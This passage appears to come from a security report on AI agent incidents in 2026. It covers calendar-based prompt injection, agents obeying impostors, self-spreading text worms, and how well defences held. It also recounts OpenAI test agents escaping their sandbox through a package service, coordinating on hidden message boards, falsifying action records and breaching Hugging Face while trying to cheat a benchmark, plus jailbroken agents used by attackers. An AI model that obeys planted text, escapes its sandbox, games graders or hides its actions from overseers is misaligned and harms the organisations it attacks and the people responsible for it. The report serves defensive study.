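On Android phones the assistant could also open other applications. In further tests it started a Zoom call that showed the user to the attacker, revealed the user's approximate location, and sent meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside website. Other invitations made it read out abuse, promote an investment or delete an event. The paper's 14 attacks include disinformation, for which the evidence is someone else's earlier demonstration, and a worm, which is only described as a way an attacker could extend the theft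 of emails.

The researchers rated the attacks using a method adapted from the car industry. They scored impact by the worst of four kinds of harm (financial, operational, safety and privacy) and likelihood by the average of six factors, including the equipment, skill and preparation an attacker would need. They rated four attacks critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. Ten of the 14, or 71 per cent, were therefore at least high, although the paper gives 73 per cent. The likelihood score measures how easily someone could attempt an attack, not how often the attempt works. Almost every attack scored "very likely", so the ratings differ mostly because of impact.

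Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement that June, Google said it had introduced software that looks for planted instructions, stricter handling of links and more user confirmations for sensitive actions. Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had sent it videos of them.

The researchers also calculated that their proposed defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they did not test this. They assumed that an attacker would then need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. Later evidence makes this assumption look optimistic. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes an automated attacker that used the model GLM-5.3 to write and revise planted text. It was allowed 25 queries against Gemini Flash 3.6, with the protections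 that Google adds around the model. It succeeded in 6 of 80 cases, and those attacks did not take months. The test covered Google's service for developers, not the consumer assistant.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which divides planted-instruction attacks into stages as security specialists do with intrusions, notes that the calendar-based video attack gave the attacker no way to send new orders. The planted text could take effect again only when the user consulted the calendar, and even then it might not work.

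### From a home to an office

The same weakness would affect any office assistant that reads messages from outside and controls equipment. The ratings in the table are the researchers' own and apply to a private home. The last column gives the nearest office equivalent.

| Effect in the study | Rating | Office equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on or off | High | Lights across a whole floor |
| Boiler on | High | Heating or cooling, perhaps in a server room |
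| Window open | Critical | An unlocked outside door |
| Live video of the user | Critical | Live video of a confidential meeting |
| Deleted calendar event | Medium | A cancelled room booking |

Doors are the most serious case, because planted instructions could unlock one for a thief. If a meeting-room display shows the assistant's answers, planted text could also put an attacker's link on the screen, and staff might trust it because it came from the company's own assistant.

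Offices are more exposed than homes in some ways. Employees routinely accept invitations from people they have never met, and a setting that admits only known senders would still allow invitations from a client whose account an attacker had taken over. Sending the same invitation to two hundred employees takes hardly more effort than sending it to one. Segmentation may not help, because the door controller has to accept commands from the assistant's service for the feature to work.

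An office also has the advantage that an administrator can apply least privilege to everyone's assistant at once. If the assistants aren't connected to the door locks, planted text can't make them unlock the doors.

### Agents that obeyed people other than their owners

Text can mislead an agent even when it isn't hidden in an invitation. In February 2026 Shapira and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, file storage and access to Discord, a group messaging service. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. All ran on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to messaging services and tools. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

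One researcher, talking to an agent he did not own, invented an urgent problem and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him the senders and subjects of 124 messages, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed it when the same person asked for the email that contained it.

Agents also had trouble telling who their owner was. When a researcher changed his display name to the owner's in an existing channel, the agent noticed that his account number had not changed and refused his requests. In a new private channel, the same agent accepted the false name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave the impostor administrative access. Checking the fixed account number every time would have prevented this on Discord, but it would not stop an attacker who had taken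 over the owner's account.

The experiment closest to the calendar attack used a shared document. A researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to it in memory. He could still edit the document and later added instructions to it. The agent refused about half the time, but he reworded the instructions after each refusal until it complied. It tried to persuade other agents to shut down, and removed people from the server. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

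Many attacks failed. One agent rejected more than 14 variations of a fake system message and refused to forge an email's sender. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not measure how often agents failed. They also let several people use the same agent, against OpenClaw's security advice, and gave the agents unrestricted command lines. The study is therefore a poor guide to how a carefully configured agent would behave, but a company that puts an agent in a staff chat channel also lets several people use it.

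### Text that spreads from agent to agent

The idea of a worm made of text comes from Morris II, an experiment with email assistants by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, two of whom later worked on the calendar study. According to Matsuoka, the assistants stored incoming messages and looked them up when drafting replies. A planted message contained instructions for the assistant to copy the message into its reply and add private information from the mailbox. If the recipient also had an assistant, the process could repeat there.

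The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose emails became public. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The recipient did not have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store, retrieve and process the message automatically. A person who read each draft before sending it could therefore have stopped the worm from spreading. Matsuoka notes that the experiment shows such a worm is feasible, but that nobody has observed it spreading on public email systems.

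Morris II worked only if the assistant happened to look up the planted message. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested longer-lasting text in *AgentWorm*. Unlike the worm that Guan and colleagues built, which breaks into machines, AgentWorm gets an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own settings. OpenClaw loads those settings whenever the agent restarts, so the agent treats the instructions as its owner's. It then passes them to other agents it meets in shared channels.

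The researchers ran isolated copies of OpenClaw with five models and attacked them through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace or a direct message. They counted an attack as successful only if the text stayed in the settings, triggered its harmful task after a restart and spread in a later conversation. Attacks succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, ranging from 40 per cent with Kimi K2.5 to 84 per cent with MiniMax M2.5. Add-ons succeeded most often, at 82 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for direct messages and 51 per cent for web pages.

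Retrying helped here, as it had for the researcher with the constitution. With DeepSeek V3.2, 54 per cent of trials succeeded on the first attempt and 78 per cent within three attempts.

In a separate test, the researchers followed 90 chains of infection for up to five steps. Chains that used add-ons averaged 4.8 steps, but those that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each agent reworded the text slightly, which made it less persuasive. An adapted version of the attack also worked on another program, Hermes Agent, in 57 per cent of 60 trials, even though Hermes scans add-ons for malicious code.

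The paper projects that AgentWorm could infect about 95 per cent or more of 40,000 OpenClaw agents if owners cleaned up only 5 per cent of infections in each round of contact. This assumes that every agent deals with five others per round and that the attack succeeds as often in real use as in the laboratory. The projected outbreak died out when the researchers assumed one contact per round and the cleanup of half the infected agents each time. They acknowledge that people in real channels might notice strange requests, and that other messages would make the planted text less prominent.

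An owner could still stop an infected agent and restore its settings, so under the working definition they would not have lost control of it. But the person who planted the text might be unable to recall the copies, except in one version of the attack, where each agent fetches new instructions from the attacker's website.

Zha and Wang tested whether such text could cross from one agent program to another, using three open-source programs that they kept anonymous while the developers worked on fixes. An automated search of the programs' code first found 31 files whose contents return to the model's context. Zha and Wang then sent one message to one agent. The planted text spread to three agents in a row within each program, and also along a chain that crossed between programs. The agents' scheduled check-ins triggered each step, with nobody intervening. In another test, an agent with few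 permissions passed the text to one that could run commands, and the second agent carried out the attacker's orders.

Both models in their comparison, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. These are older models, and Zha and Wang do not give the number of trials, so the 100 per cent figure is weak evidence about current models. The results are stronger evidence that using a mixture of programs does not by itself stop the spread.

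### Marking untrusted content

The simplest defence is to tell the agent that emails and web pages are data, not instructions. Zhang, Wei and colleagues took such warnings from OpenClaw users' advice and added them to agents running four of their models. Without any warning, AgentWorm succeeded 65 per cent of the time. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55 per cent, and an explicit rule to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53 per cent. With 180 trials at each level, the difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. A further rule protecting the settings files reduced success to 37 per cent. Once the planted text was in those files, the model read it alongside the warning and often followed the planted text because it gave more concrete steps.

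Developers can also train a model to resist planted text, or screen its input with a separate detector. These methods often do well against a fixed list of attacks but much worse against an attacker who adjusts the text after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that MetaSecAlign, a model that had let through only 2 per cent of attacks on a standard test, offered essentially no protection against adapted attacks.

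*PromptArmor* (2025), however, reports consistently low success rates for attacks on its detector, even after an automated tool had refined them. But the detector's developers ran that test themselves with one such tool, and later attackers have been more persistent.

In a more recent comparison, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested agents running seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed planted text and then with attacks adapted over up to 64 attempts per task. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack succeeded for three of the models. The last two columns divide the adapted attacks by whether they aimed to change the agent's answer or something in an application.

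| Model | Fixed text | Adapted text | Aimed at the answer | Aimed at changing something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |

GPT-5.5 did best against fixed text, but adapted text succeeded against it about twice as often as against Sonnet 5, so a test with a fixed list can rank models in the wrong order. The last column matters most for an office that connects an agent to its equipment, because unlocking a door changes something. Even the lowest figure in that column, 7.9 per cent, is high for a door lock. The attacker in this test learned the result of each attempt, which someone sending invitations to a stranger usually would not, but an attacker could first practise on their own copy of a commercial assistant.

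The newest models resist more attacks, but not all of them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the most robust model was Gemini 4 Argon. With a second copy of the model as the attacker, it resisted 87 per cent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66 per cent when it had the full allowance.

Checks outside the model have held up better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attempts to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter still has to recognise a secret to block it, and the agents at MegaCorp got a password past one by disguising it. A comparable check for office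 equipment, which would not need to interpret any text, would be a door controller that keeps doors locked at night whatever the agent requests.

### Confirmation before physical actions

Asking a person to confirm is a good defence against the calendar attack. Someone who has just thanked an assistant for reading out a schedule would probably be surprised by a request to confirm opening the window. To work, the request must name the actual device and action, and it must come from software that the model cannot influence, because planted text can affect the wording of a request that the agent writes.

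None of these studies measured how often people catch a harmful request, but there is a little evidence about the drawbacks of requiring approval. Zhang, Wei and colleagues found an OpenClaw user who reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and gave them up. Another user found that choosing "always allow" for one harmless command also approved the program that runs all other commands. An office could limit the burden by requiring confirmation for doors and cameras but not for lights, which anyone can switch back.

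Nassi and colleagues also suggest a countdown with a cancel button, but only as a last resort, because it relies on the user to stop the attack. It would therefore give no protection in an empty building.

### Separating reading from acting

A stronger approach is to accept that planted text will sometimes mislead the model, and to limit what the agent can do afterwards. OpenClaw's sandbox does part of this because, when a session ends, it discards any changes the agent made to its own settings. AgentWorm never succeeded against the sandbox. Blocking unapproved commands was less effective, because it stopped the harmful task but the text still spread from agent to agent.

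Very few people seem to use the sandbox. Zhang, Wei and colleagues collected OpenClaw settings that people had published on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and none of the 82 files they could analyse turned it on. Of 36 that were backups of settings people had used, 29 required a login, but that does not help when the planted text reaches an agent that has already logged in. People who publish their settings may not be typical. Even when turned on, the sandbox might not stop the calendar attack. It prevents lasting changes to the agent, but if the agent has permission to operate a door through an outside service, a single misleading message might still be enough to make it do so.

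Zha and Wang's defence covers both problems. They describe a persistent attack in which outside text influences what the agent writes to a file, the model later reads that file, and the agent then takes a risky action, such as sending a message or running a command. Their system labels any file that outside text may have influenced and keeps it from the model while the agent can take risky actions. When the agent has to read outside text, such as a new email, it can still summarise or sort it, but the system blocks risky actions or asks for approval until it has cleared the context or something other than the model has checked the content.

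They prove that no sequence of this kind can finish if the system controls every such read and every risky action, and its labels are never lost. The system blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three programs. They report that ordinary work continued, but give no figures for delays or for legitimate actions the system blocked.

Users of an office assistant would notice the restriction, because after reading a client's invitation the assistant could not turn on the heating in the meeting room without approval. An organisation could keep the feature by having ordinary software extract only the date, time and room number from the invitation, check that they are valid, and pass them to the heating system. The title, where the researchers hid their instructions, would never reach anything that controls a device.

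## Developers' test agents that broke into other organisations, 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents had set up a message board on one of OpenAI's internal services, and many joined the attack after reading other agents' posts there. No attacker had planted instructions for the agents.

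Most of what is known comes from three accounts. OpenAI published a technical report on its side of the incident, and Hugging Face published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and recorded reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used free access to its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

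### From a blocked download to a break-in

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal service running JFrog's Artifactory. The service fetched packages from outside for them, so every agent was connected to a machine that could reach the internet.

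| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed | |
| 12–13 May | Several began leaving notes for each other on the service | |
| 26 May | Some reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
| 26–27 June | They took administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but OpenAI let the run continue |
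| 4–7 July | Their heavy use crashed the service | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| 8 July | They found another way out and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked if its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | They took over part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI stopped the runs, found the connection and disclosed it |

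The first attempt came during training, before the ExploitGym runs. An agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, so it tried to make the package service fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. OpenAI's list of events dates the earliest such file to 20 April, so agents may have been experimenting with the service before May.

Four days later, another agent needed a missing scientific file. It left a note on the service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By the end of May, they were using the notes to share ways of reaching the internet.

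Agents scanning OpenAI's internal network triggered the alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. They advised that there was no need to stop the run. According to a lawsuit California has since brought, described in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), OpenAI mistook the activity for part of the test. This is an easy mistake to make when the test consists of hacking. An alarm that detects hacking techniques cannot distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones without a list of permitted targets.

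After the outage on 4 July, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and programs the agents had installed. They took the service offline, removed the shared login and blocked the flaws they had found. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how important the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had kept the service's connection to the outside world, and within a day agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw in the service.

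### Inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found login tokens for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset, checked that they worked and posted them to the message board. The next day agents uploaded files that exploited flaws in the system Hugging Face uses to process its users' data. The exploits first gave the agents confidential settings and then let them run commands.

OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process data for its live service. They gained administrator-level access to one cluster, a group of servers managed together, and started a highly privileged program in another. They went from a single worker to this level of access in less than 13 hours. OpenAI describes their access to the first cluster as read-only, but the program they started in the second showed that they could also make changes.

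The agents then collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging. None of these had anything to do with an ExploitGym task, and an ordinary office depends on the same kinds of systems. The agents downloaded four private code repositories, edited one repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and data on its site, and it found nothing wrong when it checked the software it distributes.

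Hugging Face, too, had failed to enforce least privilege. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's findings by the Italian firm noze, reports that one shared credential carried full administrator rights. A narrower credential would have given the agents more barriers to get past after the first server.

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. Some of these took place outside Hugging Face, because the agents had first taken over a program run by another company's customer and used it as a base. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the whole recorded campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. In its lawsuit, California counts all 17,600 actions as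 attacks on Hugging Face and extends them to 16 July, which does not match Hugging Face's records.

Some of the stolen material was briefly public. The agents used ordinary Hugging Face repositories to store files and pass commands, and an outside security company's monitoring system found two of these repositories. The system listed 544 files and retrieved 510, including largely intact internal files, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. Hugging Face could delete the repositories and cancel the stolen credentials, but it could not recall copies strangers had already made.

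### How each company found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its monitoring system uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of these alerts revealed the attack. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face cut off access on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

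Hugging Face could tell that an automated system had attacked it, but not who was running the system or which model it used. Its staff first tried to analyse the records with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. They switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and finished in hours a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack. A small office could arrange this help in advance through a security firm.

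Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. California claims in its lawsuit that the repairs occupied the company's security team for two weeks.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents took control of one of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that might let an intruder interfere with later alerts.

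These agents ran on a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They regained administrator access to the package service by using a key and some code that earlier agents had left there, so stopping the earlier runs had not removed the access they created. Similarly, in Guan and colleagues' laboratory worm experiment, stolen passwords still worked after the researchers had stopped the copies of the worm.

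On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and warned the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. The two companies realised only then that they were investigating the same attack, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, closed 311 storage areas they had used for messages and began rebuilding the affected systems. It also withdrew the package service from the agents' environment. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every version of the model family most involved, but on 29 July it found another still running. According to SC Media, JFrog has since fixed the Artifactory flaw that let the agents out, so other organisations that use Artifactory can install the update.

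### What the agents were trying to achieve

Hugging Face concluded that the whole attack was an attempt to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also describes agents looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues reach a different conclusion, based on the agents' own messages.

To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a secret text called a flag. Within hours of starting the July message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scoring system would also check their records and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. As they understand it, OpenAI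 had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have passed without attacking anybody.

This explanation is more convincing because it draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, whereas Hugging Face had only seen the attack from outside. But there was so much material that Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not check OpenAI's report. Some agents did download private test material from Hugging Face, so different agents may have had different aims.

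Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents on the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 were taking part in the attack. One agent did much of the organising and sent about a tenth of all the assignments posted while it was active. Agents handed out work, asked each other to stop conflicting experiments and sometimes got information for the group at the risk of failing their own tasks. Many took part even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

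The agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated, where the record showed a different command from the one that ran. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts may refer to different records. Either way, an organisation needs to keep a log of its agents' actions where the agents cannot change it.

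### Conditions that made the attack possible

All the agents logged in to the package service with the same credential. It also let each agent write to a space the others could read, so they could leave notes there without exploiting a flaw. After OpenAI removed the credential in July, the agents spelled out messages in folder names, because the permissions needed to install software also let them create folders. Giving each test its own copy of the packages would have removed the shared space.

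Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An agent on a solvable task had less reason to look for another way to pass.

Training had also rewarded the agents for persisting. OpenAI trains models partly by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without access to the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool to do it. It gave itself full control of its machine and used that to set the time.

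OpenAI later measured such behaviour in a training run that contributed to the model most involved. As training went on, attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised information sharing became more common. During ExploitGym, agents that worked longer on a task were more likely to join the message board. Lee and colleagues had found that instructions to persist made office agents break more rules, but these agents' persistence came from training, so deleting an instruction would not have removed it.

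People at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, but none of them stopped the tests for good. Different teams handled security, training and model behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' actions fitted none of its usual incident categories. Someone investigating a broken package service could repair it without asking why agents were using it to write to each other.

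OpenAI employees had also warned executives and the board about weak internal security, according to Reuters' sources cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The sources said that researchers often changed internal testing tools without a thorough security review of each change. OpenAI told Reuters that it checks its internal tools regularly and keeps its most sensitive projects on separate systems.

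OpenAI now has software that reads its agents' recorded reasoning and aims to alert staff to signs of cheating or attacks within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, which is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But the June alert also came in time, and the staff who investigated it let the run continue. The new rule matters at least as much as the software, because staff are now expected to pause a run if they are still unsure about a serious alert.

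### A failure of alignment or a badly built sandbox

OpenAI at first treated the attack mainly as a security failure. By 25 September it had concluded that the intrusion was "driven by models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", as quoted in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. A model is misaligned when it pursues its goals in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI still accepts that its sandbox was too weak, and it plans to address both the sandbox and the misalignment.

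Security practitioners have emphasised the sandbox. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues for isolating anything that runs code, limiting what each credential can do and monitoring the accounts that programs use. It says that "the novelty is the speed and autonomy of the operator", not the methods. Akamai's *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner* notes that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the model's safety filters. It divides the attack into seven steps and argues that none "would have raised an eyebrow in a pen test report from 2015" (a pen test is an authorised attack that tests a company's defences). Akamai sells security products, but OpenAI's own report supports much of its argument. The agents relied on exposed passwords, a shared login and excessive permissions, as did the people who attacked offices in the earlier cases.

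Some of the agents' methods were new. They found several flaws in Artifactory that its maker had not known about, so no patch was available when they used them. Installing patches promptly would not have contained the agents, but a network that gave the package service no route to the internet would have stopped these attacks despite the flaws.

The safeguards that OpenAI had switched off might have made a large difference. In its preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use reduced attacks on forbidden systems by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI had removed these protections to find out what the models could do at their most capable. That is a legitimate reason, but a test without these protections needs a sandbox that can withstand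 everything the model can do.

The sandbox's flaws explain how the agents got out, and the agents' training explains why they kept trying to. If OpenAI had isolated the package service, the same agents would probably have stayed inside, still looking for ways to cheat. The sandbox's weakness might have gone unnoticed if the agents had given up on impossible tasks. A company that buys an agent can control what the agent connects to but not how the developer trained it, so the practitioners' advice is more useful to the company even if OpenAI is right about the cause.

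OpenAI's claim that the attack arose from a rare combination of events is less convincing, because the early notes and escapes happened during ordinary training tasks, such as completing a spreadsheet. The company's later review also found many more cases. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and feared it might be the last.

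### Other organisations that test agents reached

By 2 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records. It called the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it had found. In other cases, agents had bypassed access controls, used passwords left exposed online, or filled public wiki pages with messages to each other that site owners had to clean up.

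OpenAI said in a statement quoted in El Balad's *وكلاء OpenAI يخرجون عن السيطرة* that a notification does not necessarily mean that agents broke in or saw private information. A spokeswoman added that most of the activity the company had reviewed was routine research, including visits to public pages. Working only from public records, Asymmetric Security, a firm that investigates computer intrusions, reported that between March and September OpenAI's agents had accessed data belonging to 55 organisations, including the US Department of Education and the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so the firm could not rule out access to sensitive data.

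These organisations had less chance than Hugging Face of discovering the problem themselves, because an agent reading a public page looks like any other visitor, and one using a leaked password looks like the password's owner. If Asymmetric Security's dates are right, some organisations may have waited six months for OpenAI to tell them. After the Hugging Face attack, it emerged that test agents had targeted an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Antipov reports that California's lawsuit also includes incidents involving Australian government sites, the Wikimedia Foundation and RubyGems, a public library of software.

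On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). As noted earlier, a misunderstanding with Irregular had left an internet connection open, so the models could reach real companies without breaking out of a sandbox.

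One of Anthropic's agents, running Claude Mythos 5, had setup instructions that mentioned a software package that did not exist. The agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, according to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*. PyPI acted much faster than Hugging Face or OpenAI had, but one of the systems that had already run the package was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check whether they are safe. Running the package exposed credentials that the agent then used to enter the company's systems. The company could have protected itself by running the scanner in a sandbox that held no working credentials.

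Agents also exceeded their limits when AISI tested them on the live internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The problem is harder to blame on carelessness at one company when a government institute that specialises in testing these models also had trouble confining them.

### The California lawsuit and the question of control

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of its agents at least 80 times in internal tests and had made only 27 of the cases public. Infobae's article attributes the count to the lawsuit, although its headline calls it an admission by OpenAI. Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its testing.

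The lawsuit also concerns what OpenAI did after the summer. On 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run, despite the new defences, by using the internet's address system to reach an outside chatbot. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training and evaluating its most advanced models. According to the lawsuit, the pause lasted only five days and work had resumed by 1 October. On 30 September, Bonta demanded information from OpenAI. He alleges that it replied with a 14-page letter about events it had already disclosed and provided none of the documents he had asked for.

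OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. Antipov reports that the company cites its investigation and its round-the-clock response system, and argues that all the large developers face the same risks. No court has yet tested either side's account.

Bonta uses "loss of control" broadly, for agents that went beyond their intended limits. Under the working definition, the people responsible must also be unable to direct, limit or stop them. On 27 June OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run and decided not to. Between 8 and 19 July nobody at OpenAI understood what the agents were doing, so nobody was directing or limiting them. OpenAI could still have stopped them, but did not know it needed to. Its account describes no attempt by the agents to prevent responders from shutting down the runs. Hugging Face could never stop the agents at their source and could only shut them out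 of its own systems.

Soon after the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro reports that assessors will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property.

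## Intrusions that attackers handed to AI agents, 2026

In other intrusions of 2026, criminals and suspected spies told AI agents to attack and left them to do most of the work, whereas nobody at OpenAI had asked its test agents to attack Hugging Face. The main case is Operation Snowball, in which an agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud, while the operator checked in occasionally. This was still an ordinary compromise, but the operator did far less than attackers using AI had done a year earlier.

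### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations around the world. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how the group's software directed the agent to survey targets, break in, keep access and copy data, under human supervision. The group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be security-firm employees testing defences.

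Anthropic said AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, a figure quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*. The group had about 30 targets, and some of the attacks failed. People had to check the agent's findings because some were false or already public.

Some security specialists doubted Anthropic's account. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, who wanted to see logs and asked why Claude would cooperate so readily with attackers when it obstructs other users. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks, accepted that such tools probably save labour, but thought they sped up the work of only a tiny fraction of attackers. Anthropic based its 80-90 per cent figure partly on the volume of requests,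 which may overstate the AI's share of the decisions because software can make requests much faster than a person.

### Operation Snowball

Malbear Labs, a non-profit group that studies malicious software, found the Snowball attacker's working folder unprotected on the internet and published its findings on 8 November 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the folder held reports the agent had written and more than 70 transcripts of its sessions. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, a Chinese model, with a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

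The operator chose which part of the network to attack, put three internal machines off limits and followed up on vulnerabilities the agent had listed. Other messages were only a word or two, such as "Go on" or "Stop". Malbear's founder, Anna Pham, said the operator mainly reviewed progress and set the next goal, according to Știrile ProTV's *Atacuri cibernetice cu ajutorul IA. 14 companii, vizate în două săptămâni*.

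People had also decided before the attack what the agent should pursue between messages, by writing a points scale for its break-ins. The agent awarded itself up to 50 points for a server and 2,000 for the security platform, and had 3,725 when Pham found it.

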